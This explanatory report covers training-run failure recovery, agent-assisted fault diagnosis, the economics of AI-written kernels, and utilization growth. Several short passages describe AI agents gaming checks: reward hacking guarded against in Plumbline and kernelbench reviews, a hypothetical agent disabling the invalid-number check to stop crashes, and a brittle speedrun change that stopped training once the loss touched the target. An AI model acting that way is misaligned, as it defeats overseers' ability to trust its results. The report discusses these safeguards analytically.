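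Reconnecting the chips may remain the hardest part of recovery to shorten. *PHOENIX* (2026) swaps in a spare machine without ending the job. Rebuilding the connections took most of its recovery time, which grew slowly with cluster size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) proposes dividing training among several learners that depend less on one another, so that one failure stops fewer chips. In its simulations, goodput stays high as the number of chips grows.

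On runs of 10,000 to 32,000 GPUs, the best operators lose 3 to 5 percent of their time, so better recovery can gain them little. Less experienced teams could gain much more. If Beam's run had lost 5 percent instead of 28, it would have done about a third more work in the same 20 days. At 100,000 GPUs, even Meta's new system would lose 7 to 20 percent, depending on how often the hardware fails.

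## Can AI agents diagnose and repair a failed run?

Restarting a failed run helps only if the cause of the failure has gone away. How hard that cause is to find depends on the kind of failure. A machine may break, a software fault may crash or hang the job on working machines, or the run may continue with no error and a falling loss while the model learns the wrong thing. Companies already find most broken machines with ordinary programs. Language models have begun to help with the remaining failures, which engineers often spend hours or days diagnosing from logs and code.

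### Finding the broken machine

During a hang, thousands of healthy GPUs look just as stuck as the faulty one. Salpekar and colleagues describe how Meta finds the source. Every 5 to 20 seconds, a program collects records of which collective communications each GPU has joined. When a job hangs, the program draws a graph of which collectives are waiting for which others. The blockage lies in a collective that isn't waiting for any other. The program then draws a second graph, of the GPUs inside that collective, and looks for those that never joined or that joined but made no progress.

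Suppose chips 1 to 4 are adding up gradients when chip 3 fails. Chip 4 also belongs to a group with chips 5 to 7, and that group can't start its exchange without chip 4, so all seven chips stop. In the first graph, the exchange among chips 4 to 7 waits for the one among chips 1 to 4, which isn't waiting for any other exchange. In the second graph, chips 1, 2 and 4 all wait for chip 3.

For a slow job, the program instead adds up the time each GPU spends in exchanges. The GPU with the lowest total is usually causing the slowdown, because it reaches the exchanges last and doesn't wait for the others.

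Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by injecting about 1,500 failures into dozens of jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. In the rest, the right server was on a short list of suspects, usually because the tool couldn't determine whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. An analysis takes less than 5 seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs. Real failures are probably messier than injected ones, so the success rate in production could be lower.

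A similar tool at ByteDance traces what happens within a single exchange of data between chips. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in which one GPU broke and every chip got stuck almost at once, without an error message. The job timed out after ten minutes, with no sign of which machine was faulty. Engineers reproduced the fault only after training a small model on several machines for more than six hours.

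The Mycroft tool counts the pieces of data that each GPU has prepared, that its network card has sent, and that the receiver has confirmed. If the GPU has prepared more pieces than the card has sent, the card is probably at fault. If the card has sent more than the receiver has confirmed, the problem is in the network or the receiver. If all three counts are equal and stuck partway, the GPU has stopped producing data. A stall spreads through a cluster within a few hundred milliseconds, so Mycroft monitors at most ten chips per job until a problem appears.

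In production, Mycroft detected 90 percent of stalls within 15 seconds, and in about 60 percent of cases it then identified the GPU responsible in less than 20 seconds. Over two months in late 2024, it flagged 13,221 interruptions, many of them unrelated to communication. It produced a list of suspect GPUs 1,253 times, and in 705 of those cases it narrowed the problem to a single network connection. Deng and colleagues couldn't measure how often it identified the wrong part, because nobody knows the true cause of every failure in production.

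Tencent's ARGUS also finds machines that are slow but still running. Zhou and colleagues designed it to record every kernel on every GPU all the time, which ordinary profilers can't do without slowing training too much. In their tests, PyTorch's own profiler lengthened each training step by 20 to 44 percent, while ARGUS added less than 2 percent. ARGUS compares kernel times across GPUs that do the same work. In one job on about 500 GPUs, every step was slower than it should have been, but step times were steady, so they gave no sign of a fault. Comparing the GPUs showed that one group was exchanging data far more slowly than another, and engineers traced this to faulty hardware links in two machines.

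ARGUS has five levels of diagnosis, and engineers carry out the last two by hand. Engineers needed the manual levels in a job on about 4,000 GPUs, where one chip took 173 milliseconds for a backward pass that its peers finished in 92. The automatic levels raised no alarm because the job trained on images of different sizes, which can make the times of healthy chips differ by a factor of two or three.

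### Faults that no rule describes

Rules and thresholds work best on kinds of fault that engineers have already seen. *SIGMA* (2025), by a Microsoft Research team, describes training on a cluster of up to 2,144 accelerators of a type so new that many of its failures were undocumented. At first the cluster had more than five disruptions a day.

The team built a diagnostic loop from three agents. An exploration agent proposes a hypothesis, such as a network fault, and a data analysis agent writes Python code to test it. The code gives each machine two scores: how far its readings differ from those of the other machines in the job, and how far they differ from its own readings in earlier healthy runs. All machines in a training job do much the same work at the same time, so a faulty one tends to stand out. A reasoning agent then decides whether the evidence clearly and repeatedly points to one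 machine. If it doesn't, the reasoning agent sends comments back to the exploration agent and the loop starts again. Finally, the system isolates the suspect machine and watches whether the job recovers, a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

In July 2025, a job on 2,048 accelerators stopped when many chips reported invalid numbers at almost the same moment. The agents first narrowed the suspects to seven machines whose computing activity had dropped early. In later rounds they added logs and readings from recent jobs and singled out one machine, because its log errors kept recurring and their timing best matched the start of the trouble. Isolating that machine confirmed the diagnosis.

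A second group of agents turns a solved case into a rule that ordinary software can apply next time. For example, one memory error could come from a user's bug, which doesn't affect later jobs, or from failing hardware, which can ruin them. One agent wrote a rule to tell the two apart, another ran it and fixed its errors, and a third tested it on past cases that the first had not seen. Each new version had to be at least as accurate as the last. After three rounds, which took less than an hour in total, the agents had a rule that caught the hardware faults without flagging the users' bugs.

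Microsoft's team chose both examples, and at the time of the report its engineers used the agents only offline, as an aid. The big improvement on the cluster came from rule-based automation, which between March and July 2025 cut the average time to get a job running again from 2.5 hours to about ten minutes and raised the share of hardware failures resolved without a person from 43 to 98 percent. Agents could speed up this automation by writing rules faster than people do. At Tencent, Zhou and colleagues have also begun to connect agents to ARGUS, and they report that in early use diagnosis takes minutes instead of tens of minutes.

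### Software faults

Replacing a machine does not fix a bug, and the error message often points to the wrong place. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one company's training platform, where failures serious enough to escalate took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose. Engineers often look for the cause by changing something and resubmitting the whole job, which is slow and uses a lot of chip time.

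Plumbline, a system that Amazon uses in production, has an agent search for the cause with less compute. The agent starts from the records that every chip wrote before the job failed. It forms a hypothesis and narrows it from the whole run to certain chips, then to a part of the model, a single operation and finally a line of code. At each step, it chooses the smallest test that could prove the hypothesis wrong, such as a short job on one machine or a single operation on a CPU. It reruns the original job only at the end, with one change, to confirm the cause or the fix.

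In one case, a training job for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory on eight machines. It had worked with texts of a few hundred tokens but failed on texts of up to 4,914. The records showed that each chip in the last pipeline stage had asked for hundreds of gigabytes at once, more than twice what it had free. The agent suspected an operation whose memory use grows faster than the length of the text. A test on a single machine reproduced the failure in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. Reading the code then led to the backward pass of the model's sparse attention, which set aside

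memory in bytes = (b × L) × (b × n) × 512 × 2

where b is the number of texts in a batch, L their length in tokens and n the number of stored entries per text. If n is about as large as L, four texts of 4,914 tokens need almost 400 billion bytes, and doubling their length quadruples that. The formula matched all 16 failed memory requests in the logs exactly. The whole search used about half an hour on one machine.

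Between September and October 2026, Plumbline's agent and its human reviewers found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five models, and traced 50 of them to the responsible code. The frameworks were off-the-shelf and the models had been released, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would work on a company's private code.

Anthropic reports a similar search during a live incident. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time and found that a single obscure debugging flag triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. The fault suited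 an agent well because each test must have been quick and a crash is easy to recognize.

It is also a single success that Anthropic selected. More broadly, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. In a separate test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing, and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5's in 51 percent. Since Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that Claude diagnoses better than researchers in general.

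### Runs that learn the wrong thing

Of Plumbline's 61 problems, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued without an error. The table sorts all 61 by what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| A layer failed when split over chips, used with several texts in one sequence, or run with a different kernel | 14 | 6 |
| The training text, or the part of it that the model should learn to write, differed from the official format | 12 | 11 |
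| Converting the model between file formats changed it | 10 | 5 |
| Training failed only at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Parameter updates were lost or wrong | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run differed from its checkpoint | 5 | 5 |
| A job on several machines hung or didn't start | 4 | 0 |

One framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with rows and columns swapped in one matrix of every expert. The matrices were square, so the swap didn't change their shapes. The run started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still fell and training looked stable. In another run, updates were so small that 16-bit arithmetic rounded them away, so 92 percent of the sampled parameters that should have changed stayed the same. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss calculation skipped the marker at the end of each reply, so training didn't teach the model when to stop.

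Watching the loss curve won't reveal faults like these. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that passed Plumbline's tests of whole training runs. Its other tests compare one part of training at a time with a trusted reference. The most general of them runs one training step and calculates

error = size of (gradient − reference gradient) ÷ size of reference gradient

for each part of the model. The reference comes from the model's own published code, which runs slowly and precisely on a CPU. Some difference is normal because of rounding, so Wen and colleagues first measure that noise and fail a part only if its error is more than four times as large. Steps without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the noise, and the defective steps that failed started at 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, and a milder fault could slip through.

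This method needs an independent implementation to compare against. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had none in the software versions that Wen and colleagues tested, so they couldn't check its layers this way. A company that pretrains a completely new design has no published implementation to compare with and would first have to write a slow, simple one of its own.

A run can also fail because the training recipe is bad, even if the code is correct. Microsoft's team took 14 days to trace one collapse to how it had initialized the parameters, and lost 15 days of training to it. A bug in an attention kernel took four days to find but wasted less than an hour of training. People solved both cases. The team also found a warning sign by comparing its collapsed model with several healthy mixture-of-experts models. The experts' parameters generally grow larger in deeper layers of the healthy models, but the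 collapsed model had a dip in the middle layers. The next big run had the same dip at step 6,000 and collapsed at step 30,000.

### Right answers without an explanation

An agent can identify the faulty component without knowing how the fault caused the failure. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied this in microservices, the small programs that together run a large website. They tested nine agent systems, one of them with each of two language models, on 500 faults from a train-ticket booking site and examined all 5,000 attempts. The agents had to name the faulty service and the path by which the fault spread to the service that raised the alarm.

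The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90.0 percent of cases. The same system with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus managed 79.2 percent. To score the path, Lu and colleagues counted the links between services that the agent got right:

path score = 2 × correct links ÷ (links reported + true links)

An agent that reports four links, two of them correct, scores 0.5 if the true path also has four. Even in the attempts that named the right service, no system averaged more than 0.67. The better model raised the score only from 0.66 to 0.67.

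Lu and colleagues also classified the mistakes in the failed attempts of those two combinations. The table shows how often the main ones occurred.

| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what a measurement meant | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Named a type of cause that wasn't on the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Never tested the link it claimed between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
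| Took the loudest symptom for the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Never checked the resources of a specific component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Read silence or missing data as good health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Never compared the data with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |

The weaker model more often failed to collect the evidence, while the stronger one more often collected it and misread it. Failed attempts usually took more steps than successful ones, so extra steps didn't make up for a poor search. Prompts and tools that made agents survey the data first and check their conclusion against it at the end raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 setups that Lu and colleagues tried, but didn't reduce how often agents misread measurements.

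Training runs are easier to diagnose in one respect, because the chips do identical work and can be compared with each other, while a website's services all do different things. The models in the study are also no longer the strongest. But a training cluster can mislead an agent in the same ways. A hung run can show 100 percent GPU utilization, and an agent that takes this to mean the run is healthy will look for the fault elsewhere.

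When a machine breaks, identifying it is usually enough, because the remedy is to replace it whatever the cause. With a software fault, however, an agent that finds the right component but misunderstands how it failed may write a fix that removes the symptom and leaves the fault in place.

### What still needs a person

A person approves the Amazon agent's plan for testing a new model, decides on any fix that would change what a test checks, and takes over when no single job could settle the remaining question. The agent can't loosen the fixed rules for passing a test, which guards against reward hacking. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records before the person confirms it. Wen and colleagues want to automate more of this. People still do much of the deeper hardware diagnosis. At ByteDance, Mycroft can identify a faulty GPU, but engineers often need other tools to find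 out what is wrong with it.

The harm from a wrong repair depends on what the repair changes. Removing a healthy machine forces a restart and uses up a spare. If the real fault remains, the run fails or slows down again. This nearly happened at Tencent, in a job on about 10,000 GPUs whose steps had slowed from 30 seconds to more than 90. A monitoring system detected that a network port was down on one machine, and the operators scheduled a network repair. ARGUS traced the slowdown to computation that doesn't use the network, and replacing the affected machines restored the speed at once. An agent given the same alert could easily make the operators' mistake.

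A fix that keeps a damaged run going can waste far more compute than a needless restart. An agent told to stop the crashes could skip every step that produces invalid numbers, or switch off the check that detects them. On 2,048 chips, a needless ten-minute restart wastes about 340 chip-hours, while fifteen days of worthless training would waste about 737,000. It therefore makes sense to let software replace machines on its own, but to require a person's approval or a comparison with a trusted reference for any change to the training code.

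### How much goodput can diagnosis recover?

Faster diagnosis shortens only part of each interruption, and mostly for hangs, since a crash with a clear error message is quick to locate. The share of time a run loses to locating hangs is roughly

share lost = share of failures that are hangs × time to locate one ÷ time between failures

If a run fails every three hours, as Llama 3's did, and one failure in ten is a hang, as at ByteDance, the run loses about 5 percent of its time when people take 90 minutes to find the faulty machine after each hang. If finding it takes ten minutes, the loss is 0.6 percent, and at 30 seconds it is almost nothing. Tools like Meta's and ByteDance's already provide most of this gain, so language models can add little in a well-run cluster.

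A cluster that is badly run or has new hardware has more to gain from faster recovery. Large jobs on Microsoft's cluster at first ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing. At that failure rate, a job that took 2.5 hours to recover would be running about half the time, while one that recovered in ten minutes would be running 94 percent of the time. That improvement came from rules, and agents could help a company build such rules sooner.

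Language models have also helped diagnose slowdowns, which lower MFU rather than goodput. Microsoft's team used them to investigate why some machines kept falling behind, and the models suggested two causes the team hadn't known about: leftover files in memory from earlier jobs and Python's automatic memory cleanup. Fixing both raised the average speed from 85 to 98 percent of the run's peak, so the same chips did about 15 percent more work.

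Silent faults are harder to count, because goodput includes a faulty run's steps until someone discards them. A collapse like the one that set Microsoft back 15 days would lengthen a 75-day run by a fifth, several times the share of time the best operators lose to hardware faults.

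## When does an AI-made optimization pay for itself?

A faster kernel saves chip time, but finding and maintaining it costs money. The same kernel can be a bargain for a company that spends $100 million a year on computing and a waste of money for one that spends $1 million.

### The break-even rule

Amdahl's law gives the share of chip time that a faster operation saves. Multiplying that share by the computing bill turns it into money:

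yearly saving = computing bill × operation's share of the bill × (1 − 1/speedup)

If an operation accounts for 0.5 percent of an annual compute bill and an agent makes it 1.5 times as fast, its chip time falls by a third. On a $100 million bill, the operation costs $500,000, and the speedup saves about $167,000. On a $1 million bill, it saves about $1,700.

An AI-made optimization pays for itself when it saves more than the company spends on the model's tokens, the chips used for testing, people's review time, and upkeep. If the company owns its chips, the saving is freed chip time, which is worth something only if other work is waiting for it.

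An expert at Meta needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel, which costs $12,000 to $48,000 at $150 an hour, the wage METR assumes for a junior AI researcher. An agent might do the job for around $200 in tokens and chip time, and a day of review by an engineer would add $1,200. The table shows what it takes to recover each cost within a year, again assuming a 1.5-fold speedup.

| Who does the work | Cost | Smallest bill that justifies it, if the operation takes 0.5% | Smallest share that justifies it, on a $100 million bill |
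|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, eight weeks | $48,000 | $29 million | 0.14% |
| Expert, two weeks | $12,000 | $7.2 million | 0.04% |
| Agent, with a day of review | $1,400 | $840,000 | 0.004% |
| Agent alone | $200 | $120,000 | 0.0006% |

Cheaper labor therefore makes many small operations worth optimizing. Suppose a company with a $100 million bill has 50 operations that each account for 0.1 percent of it. Making one of them 1.5 times as fast saves $33,000 a year, which is less than the cost of a kernel that takes an expert eight weeks to write. A kernel that takes two weeks would pay for itself, but writing all 50 would keep an expert busy for about two years. If agents wrote the kernels and each one got a day of review, all 50 would cost $70,000 and save $1.7 million a year. That is only 1.7 percent of the bill, because the 50 operations together account for 5 percent of it.

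Agents also deliver sooner. In the first example, with the larger bill, each week without the faster kernel costs about $3,200, so waiting eight weeks for an expert costs another $26,000 in lost savings.

### METR's 2025 estimate

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) gave an early estimate of the break-even point. METR removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench and added 14 harder ones based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent made up to 300 attempts at each task, usually building on an earlier attempt that had done well. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the programs ran 1.81 times as fast on average, and taking the best kernel from any model raised this to 2.01. If every attempt at a task was slower than the original code, METR counted the speedup as 1.

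METR spent up to $35 per agent, compared with about $1 in the original KernelBench study. It calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini paid off if the program would run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A 1.81x speedup cuts 27 hours to 15, and the 12 hours saved were worth roughly $24 to $36 at $2 to $3 an hour, which is consistent with what METR spent per agent. METR concluded that agents could serve projects that spend only hundreds of dollars on computing, where hiring a human kernel engineer would never be worth the money.

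The 27-hour figure depended on KernelBench's slow baseline, which is plain PyTorch code. METR also warned that a leading lab puts about 100,000 times more effort into a new model design than its agents had spent, guessing the lab's effort at five engineer-years. The agents could not even adapt an existing expert kernel, FlashAttention 2, to new constraints. Models have since improved a lot, and in one recent test GPT-6 Astra's kernels were faster than the experts'.

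An optimization takes much longer to pay for itself when it is measured against a stronger baseline. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' kernels with those that production software already uses. The agents' kernels ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast in isolation, but no agent made whole models more than 1.25 times as fast on average. A 1.25-fold speedup saves a fifth of the GPU time, or 40 cents per GPU-hour at $2 an hour. If a model needs a dozen new kernels and each costs $200, the company recovers its $2,400 after 6,000 GPU-hours, which is about a month on eight GPUs.

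### What agents cost now

Few groups publish the cost of a single kernel, but several have published the cost of similar work. *ServerBench* (2026) had agents build a specialized program for serving one small language model. In *FlashRT* (2026), agents deployed real-time applications that combine text with sound or images. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave each agent 12 two-hour attempts to speed up a model server. *AlphaLab* (2026) ran longer research campaigns, typically of about 50 experiments, and one of its subjects was a language-model training speedrun.

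| Work | Model tokens | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| One serving program | $2 to $127 | Not included |
| One real-time application | $75 to $167 | Not included |
| Twelve attempts to speed up a server | About $20 to $1,600 | $48 |
| One research campaign | $120 to $200 | About $100 to $600 |

The choice of model explains most of the variation in token costs. A serving program cost about $2 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $13 with GPT 6.1 Sol and more than $100 with GPT 6 Astra. *KLineage* (2026) lists the DeepSeek model's peak price as $1.20 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5 cost $25 per million in August 2026, according to *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (2026). A cheap model can be poor value. In *InferenceBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost only $82 for all 12 attempts but produced little speedup.

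The developer of kernelbench.com, a live benchmark with its own tasks, mentions single-kernel results that took 100,000 output tokens and others that took 800,000. These figures come from a funding request on Manifund, a site for charitable grants. At Opus 5's price, those tokens cost $2.50 to $20. The full token bill is higher because it also covers the code and measurements the agent rereads at every step.

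The cost of chip time depends on how long the agent works and where the company rents. *InferenceBench* used a price of $1.99 an hour for an H100, while *AIProver* (2026) cites Amazon's September 2026 cloud price of $6.88. In *ForgeKernel*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose agent 24 hours and one H100 for each kernel. At those prices, the chip would cost between $48 and $165 per kernel.

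*ForgeKernel* also shows that a new kernel can save little when the old one is good. Kernels from its own, more elaborate system were on average 1.6 percent faster than expert libraries across 22 test configurations, counting only the best run for each. For an operation that takes 0.5 percent of the bill, that speedup would save $7,900 a year for a company with a $100 million bill and $79 for one with a $1 million bill, which might not cover the smaller company's chip time. If the operation took 36 percent of the bill, as the busiest attention operation does at Alibaba, the same speedup would save the larger company about $570,000 a year.

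### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money, and above it, the person does.

METR studied this question using the nanoGPT speedrun, whose program people had already optimized heavily. It first estimated how much human labor past improvements had taken. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. A language model that read the code and discussion behind each record gave a lower estimate, which METR scaled up to match the contributors' recollections. The result was about 16 hours, or $2,500, of labor for each 1 percent.

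Six models then worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, each with 32 H100s and a $10,000 budget. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent.

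These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, a company can't keep making similar gains by running it ten times. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement, so the first run picks the easy ones and later runs find little that is new. In these experiments the agents mostly tuned settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The contest's maintainer called this "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some others as brittle, such as one that stopped training as soon as the loss first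 touched the target. His favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs, which the model found by looking at how long each step took.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks a better harness would waste less but doubts that this would change the horizons much, because the agents ran out of good ideas before they used up their budgets. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, which METR did not include in the human cost.

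METR's results are also already somewhat dated. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Fable 5 went much further than Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's tests on the version of the contest that counts training steps. METR also measured only agents working alone, while most engineers use them as assistants.

For a large company, the horizon may not matter much. If a 1 percent gain carried over to a $100 million annual training bill, it would save $1 million a year, so it would be well worth paying a person $2,500 or an agent several times as much to find it. The company has too few people who can find such gains, so an agent can be worth using even where it costs more than a person.

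### Chips tied up in testing

Testing a kernel takes only one chip, but a half-hour test of a training program on as many GPUs as Beam used would cost between $6,000 and $21,000 at the two H100 prices above. For most kernels, the entire search costs less than that.

Agents can also hold chips without using them. In *FlashRT*, the GPUs stayed reserved for the whole session, including while the model read and wrote code. Parasail, a company that serves open models, makes its agents queue for GPUs and gives them each a fixed time, according to *Efficient GPU Agents* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), a summary of a talk by a Parasail engineer. This keeps agents from leaving chips idle or taking them from customers. Together AI instead reduces the number of tests. According to Barber, the company's compiler uses a cost model and a few measurements to rank ways of splitting a model across chips, and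 sends only the promising ones to the agents.

### People who must approve the code

Together AI's agents can test hundreds of kernels in a run, and the company aims to cut the time to optimize a new model from weeks to a night. But an engineer still has to approve every change before it goes into production, however well it did in tests (Cross, 2026, *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*), because a bug in a kernel can take down a whole service.

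Oliaro and colleagues' results suggest that the caution is justified. Only 20 percent of the agents' winning sets of kernels ran correctly in complete models without further work. Some kernels failed only in combination, and 37 percent of the agents' best versions of whole layers broke when they ran together with the same agent's smaller kernels. A person or another agent has to find and repair these faults, and the cost of the kernel should include that work.

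Review can easily cost more than the search. The developer of kernelbench.com budgeted $6,000 for models, $4,000 for renting GPUs and $5,000 for his own time, most of it for checking runs for reward hacking. The $1,700 saved on a $1 million bill in the first example would pay for 11 hours of an engineer's time. Saving the same percentage of a $100 million bill would pay for about 1,100 hours, so a company with the larger bill can afford to check much more carefully.

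Automatic checks can replace part of the review. Parasail sends copies of live requests to both the old and the new version, then moves the new one into production in stages and automatically returns to the old one if something goes wrong. A person still takes part in the decision.

### Code that ages

The yearly saving lasts only as long as the kernel stays the fastest option, so a kernel replaced after six months saves half the yearly amount. Together AI redesigned FlashAttention for Nvidia's Blackwell chips because the new hardware had moved the bottlenecks, and its researchers have since ported their kernel library to Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin.

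Companies with several types of chip have to pay for the same optimization more than once, since kernel languages differ between chip makers, as Wang and colleagues note. If a company splits a $1 million bill evenly over three types of chip, each version of the kernel in the first example saves only about $560 a year. That covers the $200 cost of an agent but not the cost of a day of review.

A kernel can also go wrong when its compiler changes, even if nobody has edited the kernel. When OpenAI stopped Triton from merging multiplications and additions automatically, it adapted only its own kernels. Barber describes "a few hurried code searches" by other users when they heard that the change had already been made.

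Agents should also make upkeep cheaper, since a company can rerun the same search on a new chip. ForgeKernel keeps notes on how a chip behaves, tests each note on the hardware, and reuses them for other kernels. Without the notes, one of its kernels was 16 percent slower than the expert version, compared with 1.5 percent slower with them, while another barely changed. But the notes apply to one chip design, and Chen and colleagues say that someone must adapt and retest them before using them on another design.

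## Is the efficiency gain one-time or continuing?

The savings from one kernel end when a new chip or a better kernel replaces it. A company that keeps optimizing can collect such savings every year, but they may or may not make its computing grow faster. If the savings have a level effect, they raise the company's useful computing once, and it stays ahead of where it would have been but grows no faster than before. If they have a growth effect, they raise the growth rate, so the lead widens every year.

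The argument that better use of chips has only a level effect starts from effective compute, a measure of how many results a company gets from its chips:

effective compute = peak rate × utilization ÷ work per result

Work per result is the arithmetic it takes to produce, say, a model of a given quality. When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, so

growth of effective compute = growth of peak rate + growth of utilization − growth of work per result

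A company can raise its peak rate for as long as it can buy more and better chips, but utilization can't pass 100 percent, so growth in utilization must eventually fall to zero. A company that starts at 40 percent can gain a factor of 2.5 at most, whether people or agents do the work.

### The gain in months of growth

Suppose agents raise a company's utilization from 40 to 70 percent. The same chips then do 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 times as much useful work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that pace, capacity grows 1.75-fold in

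9 months × log₂ 1.75 = 9 × 0.81 = 7.3 months

The company therefore gains about as much as it would by waiting seven months for more chips, and even perfect utilization would gain it only about as much as waiting a year.

Epoch AI's estimate covers the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide in each quarter. Those sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Because the estimate measures additions to the world's capacity, total capacity and any one company's capacity can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's total tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold, and OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. The same gain in utilization saves a company less time when its capacity is growing faster.

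| What is growing | Growth per year | Time it takes to grow 1.75-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 7.3 months |
| World's total AI computing power, 2025 | 3× | 6.1 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 4.8 months |

If chip supply slowed to one doubling a year, the gain would equal almost ten months of supply growth. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

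A one-time gain can look like faster growth while it is happening. If the rise to 70 percent takes one year, the company's useful computing grows 4.4-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold, and then growth returns to 2.5-fold a year. If the rise takes five years, useful computing grows 2.8-fold a year until the rise ends. So a few years of good results can't show whether the gain is one-time or continuing.

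A one-time gain can also be very valuable, because its value grows with the fleet. The rise to 70 percent is worth 7,500 extra chips to a company with 10,000 chips, and 75,000 once that company has 100,000.

### How much room is left

Frontier laboratories don't appear to have published how much they could still gain, but a few figures give a rough idea. The Information's source said most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting past 40 percent. Google has shown that 70 percent is possible for some models. Wongpanich and colleagues cite a language model with 500 billion parameters that reached 72 percent of peak on 1,024 TPUs after engineers overlapped communication with calculation.

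For mixture-of-experts models, 70 percent is probably out of reach without a change in design, since the published large runs reached between 21 and 35 percent. Raising Beam from 21 percent to the 34 percent of Nvidia's benchmark would be worth about six months of growth in chip sales. The gain would be much larger for a badly run fleet. Going from the 11 percent in xAI's memo to 40 percent would multiply useful output by 3.6, worth about 17 months of that growth.

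Better scheduling offers little to a company that already schedules well. At Google, jobs of every size have all the chips they need more than 95 percent of the time, so perfect scheduling would be worth less than a month of growth.

### New chips, number formats and models reopen the gap

The simplest reply to the ceiling argument is that the ceiling keeps changing. Wongpanich and colleagues describe how utilization changes over the life of a typical accelerator at Google. When a chip first arrives, programs run far below its peak because nobody has tuned the compiler or the models for it. Utilization rises as engineers do that work, then falls near the end of the chip's life, when fewer people use it and the software is no longer as well matched to it. They illustrate this with a notional curve and publish no actual values.

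New number formats have a similar effect. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raises the peak speed of Nvidia's current chips about fourfold, but it only doubled the speed of Hu's training program. The program's share of the peak therefore fell by half, and engineers could now work to recover the lost share.

Each new chip has to be optimized again, so the work recurs, but it doesn't add a new source of growth. Suppose one chip goes from 30 to 60 percent utilization, and its successor, which has three times the peak rate, also goes from 30 to 60. Once both are optimized, the successor's useful output is three times the first chip's, which is exactly the growth in peak rate. Adding the second rise from 30 to 60 percent to that growth would count the same gain twice. Agents can raise average utilization over the cycle, for example by reaching 70 percent on every chip instead of 60, but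 this raises the level of output, not its long-run growth rate.

The gains from shorter number formats are also limited. A number can't be shorter than one bit, so a company that has reached 4-bit arithmetic can halve the length only twice more, and training quality may suffer long before that.

New chips don't always start with a wider gap between peak and achieved performance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, largely because of newer chips. That gain is the same size as the rise in utilization from 40 to 70 percent. It can't continue at that rate for long, because the roofline limits it too.

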